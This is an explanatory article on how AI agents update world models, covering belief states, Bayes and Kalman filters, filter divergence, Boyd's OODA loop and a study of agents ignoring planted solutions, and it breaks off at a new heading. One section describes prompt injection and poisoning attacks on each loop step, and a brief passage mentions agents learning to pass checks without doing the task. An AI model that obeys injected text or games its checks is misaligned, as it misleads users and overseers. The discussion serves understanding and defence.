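# How AI agents update their world models from observed outcomes, and where the updating fails

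## The observe-update-act loop and the model inside it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings, observing the result, and acting again. The surroundings may be a company's file system, a web shop, a warehouse floor or a text adventure game. Most current agents have a large language model at their centre, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) starts by quoting Anthropic's definition of agents as "models using tools in a loop".

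An agent rarely starts with a complete and correct model of its environment. When it finds that a menu has moved since the manual came out, a password has expired, or a key doesn't turn, it can correct the model. If it doesn't, it will often repeat the mistake. Engineers who tracked aircraft by radar or held furnaces at a set temperature faced the same problem long before language models existed, and much of the mathematics for correcting a model comes from them.

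This picture is usually called a world model. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions on the model before trying them for real. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) retell that history and complain that researchers now use the term for very different systems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among these systems. For agents, a broad definition works best, in which a world model is whatever an agent uses to predict what its surroundings are like and how they will respond to its actions. The model doesn't have to be complete, so a delivery robot's model can leave out the colour of the walls.

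### One turn of the loop

A user might ask an agent to fix a failing software test. The agent's language model is connected to the computer by a harness, the software that gives the model its observations, runs its actions and controls what it remembers. The harness combines the user's request, the steps so far and the latest error message into a text. The model continues that text with some reasoning (the configuration file probably lacks a port number) and then an action, a command that adds the missing line and reruns the test. The harness runs the command, which changes the file, but the test fails again with a different message. The harness adds that message to the record for the next turn.

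*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) writes this cycle as a chain of functions. The agent forms a plan from its current belief and goal, then chooses an action from the plan. The environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The agent observes part of that state, stores the action and observation in memory, and computes a new belief from the old belief, memory, action, reward and observation.

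Memory and belief have separate steps in this scheme, so an outcome can be recorded without changing the belief. A typical harness records outcomes, since appending text is trivial, but it has no mechanism for revising beliefs. Revision happens only to the extent that the model uses the new message when it generates its next text. Lin and colleagues also give the perception step the old belief as an input, alongside the new state of the environment. That seems right for language-model agents, since an agent that expects an error near the end of a log may open only that part.

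In an observe-update-act loop, the agent observes an outcome, revises its world model and chooses its next action.

### A locked door and its key

Suppose an agent in a text game is standing at a locked cellar door with a brass key. One part of its world model, the situation state, describes how things are now, including that the door is locked and the agent has the key. Another part, the dynamics rules, describes what an action does under given conditions. One rule is that turning the brass key in the cellar lock opens the door. The agent uses the state and the rule to predict that the door will open, but when it turns the key, the door stays shut.

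A prediction error is the difference between what the world model predicted and what the agent observed. It shows that something is wrong, but not what. The rule may be false because the lock takes the steel key. Or the rule may be correct and the situation state false, because someone has bolted the door from inside. It's also possible that the door did open and the game printed a misleading message.

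These diagnoses call for different updates. A bolt affects only this door at this moment, while a corrected rule about keys will still apply tomorrow, and perhaps to other doors. An agent that blames the key when the door is bolted will throw away a good key, and one that makes the opposite mistake will wait for someone to unlock the door. Trying the steel key next would help the agent tell which explanation is right, but turning the brass one harder mostly would not. Some agent designs, including EvoBelief, keep the situation and the rules in separate records.

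### Hidden states and belief states

The standard formal description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. The environment is always in some state that the agent cannot see directly. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, which is what "Markov" means here. The agent then receives an observation, which gives partial and possibly faulty information about the new state. A reward measures how well the agent is doing.

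Because the state stays hidden, the agent needs a substitute for it, ideally a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the situations the agent may be in, given all it has seen and done. Lin and colleagues describe a smart-home agent that sends a command to turn off the lights. The command works 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise a network delay or system error leaves the lights on. Just after sending the command, an agent that trusts those figures should assign a probability of 0.9 to the lights being off and 0.1 to their being on. If it then receives a camera image and knows how reliable the camera is, it can update these probabilities with Bayes' rule. An agent that records only "lights off" no longer represents the chance that the lights are on, so it has no reason to check.

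Language-model agents rarely keep explicit probabilities like these. Lin and colleagues use "belief state" more loosely, to mean the agent's internal, subjective understanding of its environment. The strict definition is still a useful standard because it specifies what an agent with unlimited computing power should conclude from the same evidence.

The textbook process assumes that the dynamics are known, but an agent in an unfamiliar building must still learn which key fits which lock. One solution is to treat the unknown rule as an unchanging part of the hidden state. The agent can then use the same method to learn the rules, although the number of possibilities to track grows very fast.

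### Where the model sits

A language-model agent keeps its world model in several places at once, and they differ a good deal in what can change them.

| Store | Example | What changes it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights, the numbers that training sets | Keys open locks | Further training; developers usually freeze the weights during a task | Later training can overwrite it |
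| Context window, the text the model reads at each step | "You turn the brass key. The door stays shut." | The harness appends each new action and observation | The window fills and the harness cuts or summarises it, or the session ends |
| Written notes or a memory database | "Brass key does not fit cellar door" | The agent or the harness adds, rewrites and deletes entries | A bad rewrite destroys it, or no search ever brings it up again |
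| Program code | A function that returns "open" for the steel key only | The agent edits the code and runs it again | An edit overwrites or breaks it |

When an agent's weights are frozen, anything it learns while working must be stored in its context, notes or code, where it competes with what the weights already hold from training. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai explain why training alone is not enough for physical systems: a language model from years ago can still answer questions about quantum mechanics, but a machine's condition keeps changing, and its rarest and most dangerous faults may never have appeared in any training data.

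The stores can also contradict one another. The weights may favour brass keys for brass locks, and a note from last week may recommend the brass key, while the context records three failed attempts with it. A correction helps only if it reaches the store that determines the next action. If it stays in the context, it is lost when the session ends. Saving it to the notes keeps it available for later sessions, which is useful until someone changes the lock and the note becomes outdated.

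Code is the only one of the four that a developer, or the agent itself, can run on past situations to compare its predictions with what happened. An expectation somewhere in the weights can't be checked this way.

### Boyd's loop

The best-known description of a loop like this is the OODA loop. John Boyd, a fighter pilot and US Air Force colonel, divided what a combatant does into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He wrote little down and explained his ideas mainly in briefings, so people have often had to learn about the loop secondhand.

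Boyd (2018), in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of slides from 1987, describes orientation as the impressions of the world that a person builds from inheritance, culture, previous experience and unfolding events. He calls it "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how one observes, decides and acts. Each pass through the loop also shapes later orientation, so orientation both holds the world model and is the step that revises it. Boyd's final diagram, which appears complete in Air University's *Errata* to that book, adds the label "hypothesis" to decision and "test" to action, and on this view every action tests the model behind it.

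Boyd was already worried about bad models in his September 1976 essay "Destruction and Creation", before he had the full loop. A reader commenting on *Bookends* (2016), a post on the Boyd blog Slightly East of New, points out that the essay never mentions OODA loops and that in a 1977 interview Boyd still spoke only of observing, deciding and acting. He added orientation over the next few years.

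Boyd's essay is about how well a set of concepts fits the reality it is supposed to describe. *Far from Analogies* (Richards, 2017) describes the three ideas the essay rests on. From Gödel, Boyd takes the result that a sufficiently rich formal system cannot prove its own consistency. From Heisenberg he takes the idea that observers influence what they observe, and from the second law of thermodynamics the idea that disorder grows in anything closed off from its environment. He concludes that a continued inward effort to improve the fit "will only increase the degree of mismatch". His remedy is to break old concepts into parts and build new ones from the pieces. In a later briefing he builds a snowmobile this way, using the skis from a skier, the outboard motor from a motorboat, the handlebars from a bicycle and the rubber treads from a toy tractor, and discarding the rest.

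Richards insists that Boyd applied the three principles directly, not as analogies, but grants that Boyd's conclusions are not mathematical proofs. They are not, because a pilot's picture of a dogfight is not a formal system of arithmetic. The word "only" also goes too far, since an agent that rereads its notes may find two that contradict each other and drop the false one. The sound part of the argument doesn't depend on physics. Thinking harder about a model can make it more coherent, but checking whether it matches the world takes new observations. Boyd's argument therefore applies to a language-model agent that explains a failed test at length but never runs another.

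Popular accounts mostly leave this out. INFORMS (2010), the operations-research society, remarked that people often reduce Boyd's work to the conclusion that "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Boyd did recommend a faster tempo than the adversary's in his own charts, which Slightly East of New (2010) reproduces, but the reason he gave on the same chart was that opponents would be unable to form mental images that agree with the patterns they face. Speed works by making the other side's world model go wrong faster than they can repair it. On another slide, reproduced in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), Boyd advises going through the loop "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity", so quickness is one element of three. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a contest in which the side with the better orientation keeps the initiative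 against an opponent whose loop is inherently faster.

Brown and Osinga note that Boyd drew no diagram of the loop until 1995, two years before his death. For most of the two decades before that, audiences had only four words in a ring, which may be why so many of them remembered the cycle and forgot the orient step. If a software agent doesn't update its model between turns, doubling its turns per minute only makes it repeat the same mistake twice as often.

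### When the observations come from an opponent

Boyd's pilots could trust their instruments up to a point, because a radar return depends on physics and fooling it took stealth or jamming. Raghavan and Schneier argue that AI agents lack this protection because much of what they observe is text, which anyone can write. A web page can contain a sentence that reads like an instruction from the user, and the model may follow it. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data in the same form.

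They describe attacks on each step of the loop. Observation is open to injected text and spoofed sensors. Attackers can influence orientation months in advance by planting material in training data. Corrupted fine-tuning can lead to bad decisions, and tools with false descriptions can lead to wrong actions. Speed is "irrelevant when the adversary controls your sensors and actuators", and may even do harm, because a faster loop leaves less time for checking.

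The damage also lasts, because when the harness summarises a contaminated conversation, the summary may still contain the injected instruction. The harness can clear the record instead, but then the agent loses everything else it had learned.

Their essay argues its case without reporting measurements, and its broadest claim, that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations, is too strong. A reader objected in a comment below it that shops and hospitals run on unreliable people and mostly work. They manage this by cross-checking independent sources, and agents can do some of that too. Updating still has a limit, because an agent can revise its model perfectly after a forged observation and end up further from the truth than before. The formal framework can represent distrust through the probabilities that link hidden states to observations. An agent that assigns some chance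 to a page saying the door is open when it is locked will change its belief less after reading the page. However, someone has to supply that probability, and a determined attacker will work to make it wrong.

### Why a capable agent needs a predictive model at all

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent needs a world model to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals nearly as well as the best possible agent would. They showed that such an agent's choices alone contain enough information to reconstruct, approximately, how the environment responds to actions. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change.

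The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Ask it to turn the brass key twenty times so that either the door opens at most fifteen times or it opens more than fifteen times, and make its first move commit it to one of the two. A competent agent picks the likelier option. Raise and lower the threshold, and the point at which the choice flips gives away the success rate of the key. For a true probability p, goals of up to n successive sub-goals and a shortfall δ against the best possible agent, the error of the reconstruction is at most

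√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.9, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.06. It shrinks as goals get longer, so longer tasks require a more accurate model. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimise only for the next step, and Richens and colleagues show that nothing about the environment's probabilities can be recovered from such agents' behaviour.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they see only in part. Strangely, as Cifuentes points out, the goals refer to the true hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. The extension still assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed.

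That assumption matters a great deal for updating. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean the transition probabilities, which are dynamics rules, not a representation of the current state. Their theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a capable agent to have a fairly good model of the rules, as long as the rules don't change. It does not cover a building where a locksmith has changed the locks, or one where a key can snap off in a lock and leave the agent unable to go back. It also does not show whether the agent plans with the model that its behaviour encodes.

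### Where updating can fail

Each stage of the loop has its own failures. The most basic is correcting by more or less than the evidence warrants, so that the agent overreacts to noise or underreacts to new information. An agent may also ignore a decisive observation that is already in its record. In an unfamiliar environment, a handful of outcomes can suggest the wrong general rule, and a correct rule can become outdated when the environment changes without producing an error message. An agent that revises its model towards whatever raised its score can learn to pass the check without learning the task behind it. An agent's own actions also limit what it learns. If it never tries the steel key, for example, it gets no evidence about that key. Over many steps, small errors stay in the record and lead to larger ones.

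## How far an estimate should move after each observation

How far an agent should change its mind after an observation depends on how sure it was beforehand and how reliable the observation is. One reading from a poor thermometer is little reason to revise the average of a thousand earlier readings, unless the temperature may have changed since then. Probability theory gives exact rules for this update, which apply both to estimating a spacecraft's position and to judging whether a door is locked. Researchers now use these rules as a standard for assessing how language models revise beliefs.

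### The Bayes filter

The general method for keeping a belief state up to date is the Bayes filter. Suppose an agent assigns a probability b(x′) to each situation x′ it may be in, takes action a, and then receives observation o. It begins by predicting where the action has left it:

b⁻(x) = Σ P(x | x′, a) b(x′), summed over every earlier situation x′.

The term P(x | x′, a), called the transition model, is the probability that action a turns situation x′ into situation x. It contains the agent's dynamics rules, written as probabilities. The minus sign marks a belief that doesn't yet include the new observation. To include it, the agent reweights each situation:

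b⁺(x) = P(o | x) b⁻(x) / Σ P(o | y) b⁻(y), summed over every situation y.

The likelihood, P(o | x), is how probable the observation would be if x were the true situation. The denominator is the probability the agent gave this observation in advance. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In the smart home described earlier, the prediction step gives a probability of 0.9 that the lights are off and 0.1 that they are on. A camera that is right 95 per cent of the time then shows a lit room. The weight for "on" is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and the weight for "off" is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the probability that the lights are on rises from 0.1 to 0.68. A second picture of a lit room raises it to 0.98, but only if the camera's errors are independent. If the camera has frozen, the second picture repeats the first and should not change the estimate.

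The rule is hard to apply in practice because it requires so much calculation. A building with 30 doors, each locked or unlocked, has over a billion possible situations, and an agent that applied the rule literally would have to update a probability for every one.

### The Kalman filter and its gain

A quantity such as a position or a temperature can take infinitely many values, but in 1960 Rudolf Kalman published a method that reduces the calculation to a few lines of arithmetic. This method, the Kalman filter, is the exact Bayes filter when the system is linear and all its random disturbances follow bell curves (Gustafsson and Hendeby, *Kalman Filter Properties*). *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) traces the filter's first publicly known use to NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 1960s. The Apollo spacecraft later carried such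 filters on board.

For a single quantity that the sensor measures directly, the filter stores an estimate m and a variance p, the average squared error it expects in that estimate. Each reading z triggers four calculations:

- predicted variance: p⁻ = p + q
- gain: k = p⁻ / (p⁻ + r)
- corrected estimate: m⁺ = m + k(z − m)
- corrected variance: p⁺ = (1 − k) p⁻

The process noise q is the variance of the quantity's change between readings, and r is the variance of the sensor's errors. The difference z − m is the prediction error, and the gain k is the fraction of it by which the estimate moves. The gain is close to 1 when the sensor is much more accurate than the prediction, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading, and close to 0 when the prediction is much more accurate, so the estimate hardly moves.

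The measurement z appears only in the third line, so, as Gustafsson and Hendeby point out, an engineer can calculate every future variance before the first measurement arrives. This is convenient on a small flight computer, but it also means the filter computes the same confidence whether its predictions are accurate or badly wrong.

### A jump from 0 to 10

Suppose a sensor has measurement variance 1. The true value stays at 0 for 100 readings, then jumps to 10 without warning.

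A filter that assumes a constant world sets q to zero. If it starts with no information about the value, its gain at the nth reading is 1/n, so its estimate is the average of all the readings so far. After 100 readings, just before the jump, its error variance is down to 0.01. But the first reading of 10 then gets a gain of 1/101 and moves the estimate by only about 0.1. After m readings at the new value, the estimate is near 10m/(100 + m), so it takes 100 of these readings to get halfway and 900 to reach 9.

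Setting q to 0.05 instead allows for a small random change before every reading. The gain then stops falling at 0.2, where each reading removes as much uncertainty as the process noise adds. After the jump, each reading cuts the remaining error by a fifth, from 10 to 8, 6.4 and 5.1, so the estimate covers about half the jump in three readings. However, the estimate is noisier when the value stays constant. A fixed gain k then leaves an error variance of r × k/(2 − k), which is about 0.11 here, eleven times that of the averaging filter.

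| Fixed gain | Error variance while the value is constant | Readings to get about halfway after a jump | Process noise for which this gain is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 69 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 14 | 0.0026 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |

Every choice of gain trades noise against lag, because the gain multiplies both the sensor's error and any real change. If the quantity wanders at random and the designer knows how fast, one gain gives the smallest average error. Usually the designer has to guess how fast, and a wrong guess makes the estimate either too noisy or too slow to follow real changes. No row of the table is a good fit for a sudden jump after a long stable period.

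### When the computed error shrinks and the real one grows

A hundred readings after the jump, the averaging filter's estimate is still off by about 5. That error is about seventy times the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) that the filter computes for its estimate, which is 0.07.

Engineers call this filter divergence. Anderson and Moore (1979), in *Optimal Filtering*, define it as a computed error that stays bounded while the actual error becomes very large by comparison, or grows without bound. In their worked example, the true value takes a small random step at each reading, with no sudden jump, but the filter is designed for a constant. Its computed variance therefore falls roughly as one over the number of readings, while the variance of the actual error grows in proportion to that number. A slow, steady drift also causes divergence. If the value rises by 0.01 per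 reading, then after 1,000 readings the average is 5 behind, with a computed standard deviation of 0.03. Anderson and Moore describe the old data as "saturating" the filter, so that it learns the wrong state.

Engineers met this problem early, when the Kalman filters they used to determine orbits diverged. Jazwinski (1968), in *Adaptive filtering*, proposed a way to prevent this. Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, analysed when the errors become unbounded. He demonstrated both "apparent" divergence, in which the actual error settles well above the computed error, and "true" divergence, in which the actual error never settles. He also found that adding process noise may or may not cure the problem.

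A very accurate sensor can make a filter overconfident. *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), describes how engineers found this problem while preparing for Space Shuttle flights in the early 1970s. A spacecraft's filter treats the curved relation between position and measurement as a straight line. When the initial position was poor and the sensor very accurate, the computed uncertainty shrank faster than the actual error, and the estimate stopped responding to new measurements even when they differed from it considerably. The Shuttle filter therefore increased the prediction's share of the uncertainty by 20 per cent in the denominator of the gain, as long as the position uncertainty exceeded 1,000 metres. For a single quantity, the gain becomes p⁻/(1.2p⁻ + r), where p⁻ is the variance of the prediction and r is the variance of the measurement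 error, so it cannot exceed about 0.83. The estimate then moves slightly less after each measurement, and the computed uncertainty shrinks more slowly.

A filter that leaves out a source of error understates its uncertainty, which the handbook calls "filter smugness". For example, a sensor may have a constant offset that nobody has measured, typically about 0.5 in size. Averaging 1,000 readings reduces the random part of the error variance to 0.001, but the offset still contributes 0.25. A filter that omits the offset will report only the 0.001. In the 1960s, Stanley Schmidt solved this by keeping the unknown quantity in the uncertainty calculation without trying to estimate it, so the reported variance always includes the offset's 0.25.

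Errors that repeat from one reading to the next have a similar effect, because the formulas treat each reading as independent evidence. Carpenter and D'Souza's handbook warns against feeding one filter's output into another for this reason, even when the first filter's stated accuracy is correct. An agent makes much the same mistake when it rereads its own summary and counts it as an independent report. Rounding can also contribute. In a study of a spacecraft approaching a planet, Thornton and Bierman (1976) found that numerical errors in the usual algorithms could grow large enough to hide the effects of a bad model.

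### Keeping the gain above zero

Several remedies limit how confident the filter can become. The simplest is to add process noise, as the filter with gain 0.2 does. Anderson and Moore consider this one of the easiest remedies, though they report a pessimistic verdict on attempts to calculate the right amount of noise. Adding process noise also makes the agent's estimate permanently noisier, even if the world never changes.

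Gaps in the data cause another problem, because the computed variance grows by q at every step without a reading. In their handbook, Carpenter and D'Souza write of sensor offsets that "Random constant models can become stale, and random walk models can overflow". They recommend a compromise in which the offset wanders but tends to return to zero, so that its variance levels off. After a long gap, however, the estimate of the offset will also have shrunk towards zero, even if the real offset is still there.

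A forgetting factor gives old readings less weight. If each reading counts 0.8 times as much as the next one, the gain settles at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, the same value as with process noise of 0.05. Anderson and Moore prove that, in general, exponential weighting has the same effect as assuming more process noise. The two methods therefore express essentially the same assumption, but a designer may find it easier to specify how long data stay useful than how fast the world changes.

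The forgetting factor doesn't have to stay fixed. In *Adaptive Fading Kalman Filter with an Application* (1994), Xia, Rao and colleagues adjust it according to how well recent readings match the predictions. In one simulation, they left a constant push of 0.4 per step out of the filter's model. An ordinary Kalman filter went wrong, while the adaptive one forgot old data quickly at first and almost eliminated the error. They also used the adaptive filter at a paper mill in China to infer the weight of the paper, which the machine had no sensor to measure. Adjusting the factor only helps if poor predictions come from a bad model. A run of noisy readings can look the same, and the filter will then throw away good data.

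A limited-memory filter is stricter and drops readings entirely after a certain age. Averaging the last nine readings gives an error variance of 1/9, or 0.11, the same as a fixed gain of 0.2. After the jump, this average takes four or five readings to get halfway to the new value, compared with about three for the fixed-gain filter. After nine readings, the average contains no trace of the old value, while the fixed-gain filter still has 13 per cent of the error. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, launched in 1998, determined its orbit during its cruise from about four weeks of asteroid sightings, and moved this window forward a week at a time. According to Carpenter and D'Souza's handbook, the probe kept each week's orbit as a starting point for the next calculation but discarded the computed confidence, because simulations had shown that it could easily constrain the new solution too much.

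Sometimes an agent knows when to discard old data because its own action has made them out of date. The spacecraft that hit comet Tempel 1 for NASA's Deep Impact mission made up to three course corrections in its last hour and a half, and after each one its software discarded all the earlier data and started again.

### Testing the prediction errors

A filter can also keep its high confidence until the readings contradict it. The standard test divides the squared prediction error by the variance that the filter expects for it:

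d² = (z − m)² / (p⁻ + r).

If the model is right, d² averages 1 and exceeds 9 about once in 370 readings. In the jump example, the averaging filter's predicted variance is 1.01, so the first reading of 10 gives a d² of 99. The test detects the change on that reading, even though the estimate has barely moved.

Deciding what to do about a high score is harder. Gustafsson and Hendeby treat it as a sign of an outlier, a faulty reading that the filter can skip. When Deep Space 1 flew past the asteroid Braille in 1999, it used a separate filter without such a check, because its designers had assumed that the asteroid would be extremely bright. The first observation was bad, presumably because a cosmic ray had hit the camera. It shifted the computed orbit by 30 kilometres, and the camera pointed in the wrong direction for the rest of the encounter. According to the preface to Carpenter and D'Souza's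 handbook, no failure on NASA's many missions was ever attributed to an extended Kalman filter, the version for curved relations. The Braille flyby is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless one blames only the missing check.

For a probe's flyby of the comet Borrelly in 2001, engineers had the software collect images for 22 minutes before it updated anything. The software compared the readings in groups of three and rejected those that repeatedly disagreed with their neighbours. The probe kept the comet's nucleus in view and took detailed pictures of it.

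But a rule that skips every surprising reading fails after a real change. In the jump example, the averaging filter would reject the first reading of 10 and nearly all later ones, because its estimate stays at 0 and its variance at 0.01. With process noise of 0.05, the limits would eventually widen enough for the filter to accept a new reading, but usually only after it had rejected more than a hundred correct ones. An agent can't tell from a single large prediction error whether the reading was faulty or the world changed, but it often can after a few more readings, since a cosmic ray is unlikely to hit the camera in the same place three times in a row.

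Suppose the averaging filter restarts whenever three readings in a row score above 9 on the same side. Three readings after the jump, it drops the old readings and averages the three new ones, giving an estimate near 10 with a variance of about 0.33. A hundred readings later, its variance is back to 0.01. In this example, it does better than any row of the table.

This is a simple form of change-point detection, which looks for when the data began to follow a different pattern. It works well here because the jump is ten times the sensor's standard deviation. A jump of 0.5 would push a single reading past the limit only about once in 150 times, and three such readings in a row would almost never occur. Averaging 100 prediction errors would make that smaller jump obvious, but it takes 100 readings. A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms, each of which discards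 good data. Change-point detection therefore replaces the trade-off between noise and lag with one between false alarms and delay, which is often better, especially when changes are rare and large.

A filter can also respond less drastically. The method in Nahi and Schaefer's *Decision-directed adaptive recursive estimators* (1972) continually checks whether the computed and actual errors are consistent, and adjusts the computed variance when they aren't. It doesn't require identifying whether the inconsistency comes from a wrong model, bad starting values or rounding. In their handbook, Carpenter and D'Souza similarly recommend a way to reset the uncertainty without changing the estimate, for when the filter has started rejecting readings but its estimate still looks sound. They also recommend letting operators force the filter to accept a type of measurement that the automatic test would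 reject.

### Several models side by side

Instead of choosing one value of q, a designer can run several filters at once, each with its own model, and let the readings decide between them. Kim, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *A Single-Pass Noise Covariance Estimation Algorithm in Nonswitching Multiple-Model Adaptive Kalman Filters*, use this approach for systems whose noise levels occasionally jump. Their earlier method relied on change-point detection, and its accuracy suffered whenever the detector was inaccurate. In the newer one, every model j starts with the same weight, and each reading changes the weight by Bayes' rule:

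new weight of j = L(j) × old weight of j / Σ L(i) × old weight of i, summed over all models i.

L(j) is the likelihood that model j gave to the reading. The overall estimate is the average of the filters' estimates, using these weights.

In the jump example, the two candidates could be the averaging filter and the filter with process noise of 0.05. After 100 quiet readings, the odds would typically favour the averaging filter by about 50 to 1. The first reading of 10 is about 12,000 times as likely under the filter with process noise, so the odds shift to more than 200 to 1 in that filter's favour. The combined estimate therefore stays steady before the jump and adjusts quickly after it, but it requires running two filters.

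Neither candidate was right, though. The favored one's prediction was off by nine standard deviations, and it was favored only because the averaging filter did worse. Kim and colleagues assume that the system follows one of the listed models. When it doesn't, the weights still add up to one, and they generally concentrate on the model that gives the data the highest probability on average, even if that probability is very low.

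As a result, the filter can assign almost all the probability to a wrong candidate. Suppose the two candidates are a constant value of 0 and a constant value of 10, the measurement variance is 1, and the true value is 4. After a single reading of 4, the filter assigns 0 a probability of more than 99.99 per cent. If the true value is 5, the noise in the readings determines which candidate the filter favours. Most of the time it will assign almost all the probability to one wrong value, and occasionally it will switch to the other.

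Suppose an agent trying to open a locked cellar door considers only two possibilities, that the brass key is the right one or that the steel key is. It starts with even odds and thinks the right key works 95 per cent of the time. In fact, someone has bolted the door from inside. When the brass key fails, the odds move to 20 to 1 in favour of steel. When the steel key fails, they return to even. The agent can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and alternate between the keys indefinitely, because the rule only shifts probability among the possibilities the agent considers, and a bolted door isn't one of them.

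The evidence that the list is incomplete is in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the probability of the observations under all the candidates combined. After three failures with each key, it has fallen to about 1 in 8,000. Dividing by the denominator removes this evidence from the weights, so the agent has to record the denominator separately or test the prediction errors directly. Even then, a low value doesn't identify the missing possibility. Gustafsson and Hendeby advise restarting a filter after bad readings or numerical trouble, but redesigning it when the model is wrong. The agent at the cellar door has a wrong model, so restarting it would only make it try the brass key again.

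## Whether agents use the evidence they find

A language-model agent can fail to use an observation that is already in its context, because it has no explicit formula for updating its estimates. A Kalman filter has such a formula, and every new reading enters it, though the filter can give a reading too little weight. For language-model agents, it therefore makes sense to ask whether an observation changes anything the agent does before asking whether the agent updates by the right amount.

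### Solutions left in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents use what they find by leaving the complete solution to a task where the agent would come across it. They used three benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically scored tasks. Terminal-Bench has command-line jobs such as system administration, SWE-Bench Verified has real bug reports from software projects, and AppWorld has everyday chores in simulated email, notes and calendar apps. In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

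The researchers counted a solution as seen when it appeared in the agent's context, and as used when any of the agent's commands referred to it, even just to open the file. The ranges below cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further on command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution | Success rate of gpt-oss-120b without and with a planted solution |
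|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5%, 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9%, 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% | 40.5%, 43.1% |

The Terminal-Bench figures are the best of the three, but they come from runs in which the prompt told the agent to investigate every file it discovered. With that prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37 per cent of runs, compared with 23 per cent with a plain prompt. GLM-4.7 used the solution in about 63 per cent of the Terminal-Bench runs in which it saw it, so Engländer and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs.

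More reasoning helped on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solutions it saw 18 per cent of the time at low reasoning, 37 per cent at medium and 46 per cent at high. On AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

Extra tools had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, adding a dedicated file editor to the command line cut gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution from 17 to 11 per cent in one harness and from 16 to 8 per cent in another. The researchers conjecture that an agent with an editor starts editing straight away, while an agent without one has to look around first. Removing the editor would still be a bad way to make an agent more observant, because in the second harness gpt-oss-120b solved 51 per cent of the ordinary tasks with the editor and 6 per cent without it. This doesn't fit the paper's claim that the settings that maximise curiosity also give the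 best performance on ordinary tasks, although the claim holds for the prompts the researchers tried.

Training data also affected how often the model used the planted command. The researchers trained one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld's own training tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy solved more tasks at the first attempt, 44 per cent against 35, but used the planted command less often. With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained copy solved slightly more. The researchers suspect that models underuse such discoveries because the tool outputs in the usual training examples nearly always fit the expert's plan, so the examples rarely show a plan changing in response to a surprise. They tried three kinds of training to correct this, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared during a task, but none made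 the model use the planted command more often.

### Whether it is wrong to ignore a planted answer

Copying a leaked answer looks a lot like cheating, and developers generally don't want agents to do it. A script of unknown origin could also be an attack, like the prompt injections described earlier. If agents didn't use the solution for either reason, the experiment would count good behaviour as a failure.

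To check whether agents were deliberately avoiding the solution, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting, in runs that never used the solution. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench, agents never mentioned the solution in more than 96 per cent of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention it in half of the runs, mentioned it without following up in another 45 per cent, and preferred to solve the task itself in 5 per cent. A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its choice, so this check can't rule out that some agents held back without saying so.

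The file names are better evidence of inattention. gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.5 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs when the file was called README.md, almost exactly as often as when it was called solution.sh. An agent that avoided leaked answers on principle would have no reason to leave a README unopened. Use also rose from 37 to 53 per cent when the researchers asked the agent, after it first saw the solution, whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Most of the neglect on Terminal-Bench therefore looks like inattention. The AppWorld result is harder to interpret, since the answer was openly advertised in the help text and extra reasoning made no difference.

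An agent that wants to avoid cheating can still tell the user that it has found a file labelled as the solution. If it never notices the file, it can't report it, and it may also miss a legitimate surprise, such as a note that the cellar lock has been changed. The experiment didn't test such ordinary surprises, though, and a solution file may be a special case.

### Ignored evidence in scientific work

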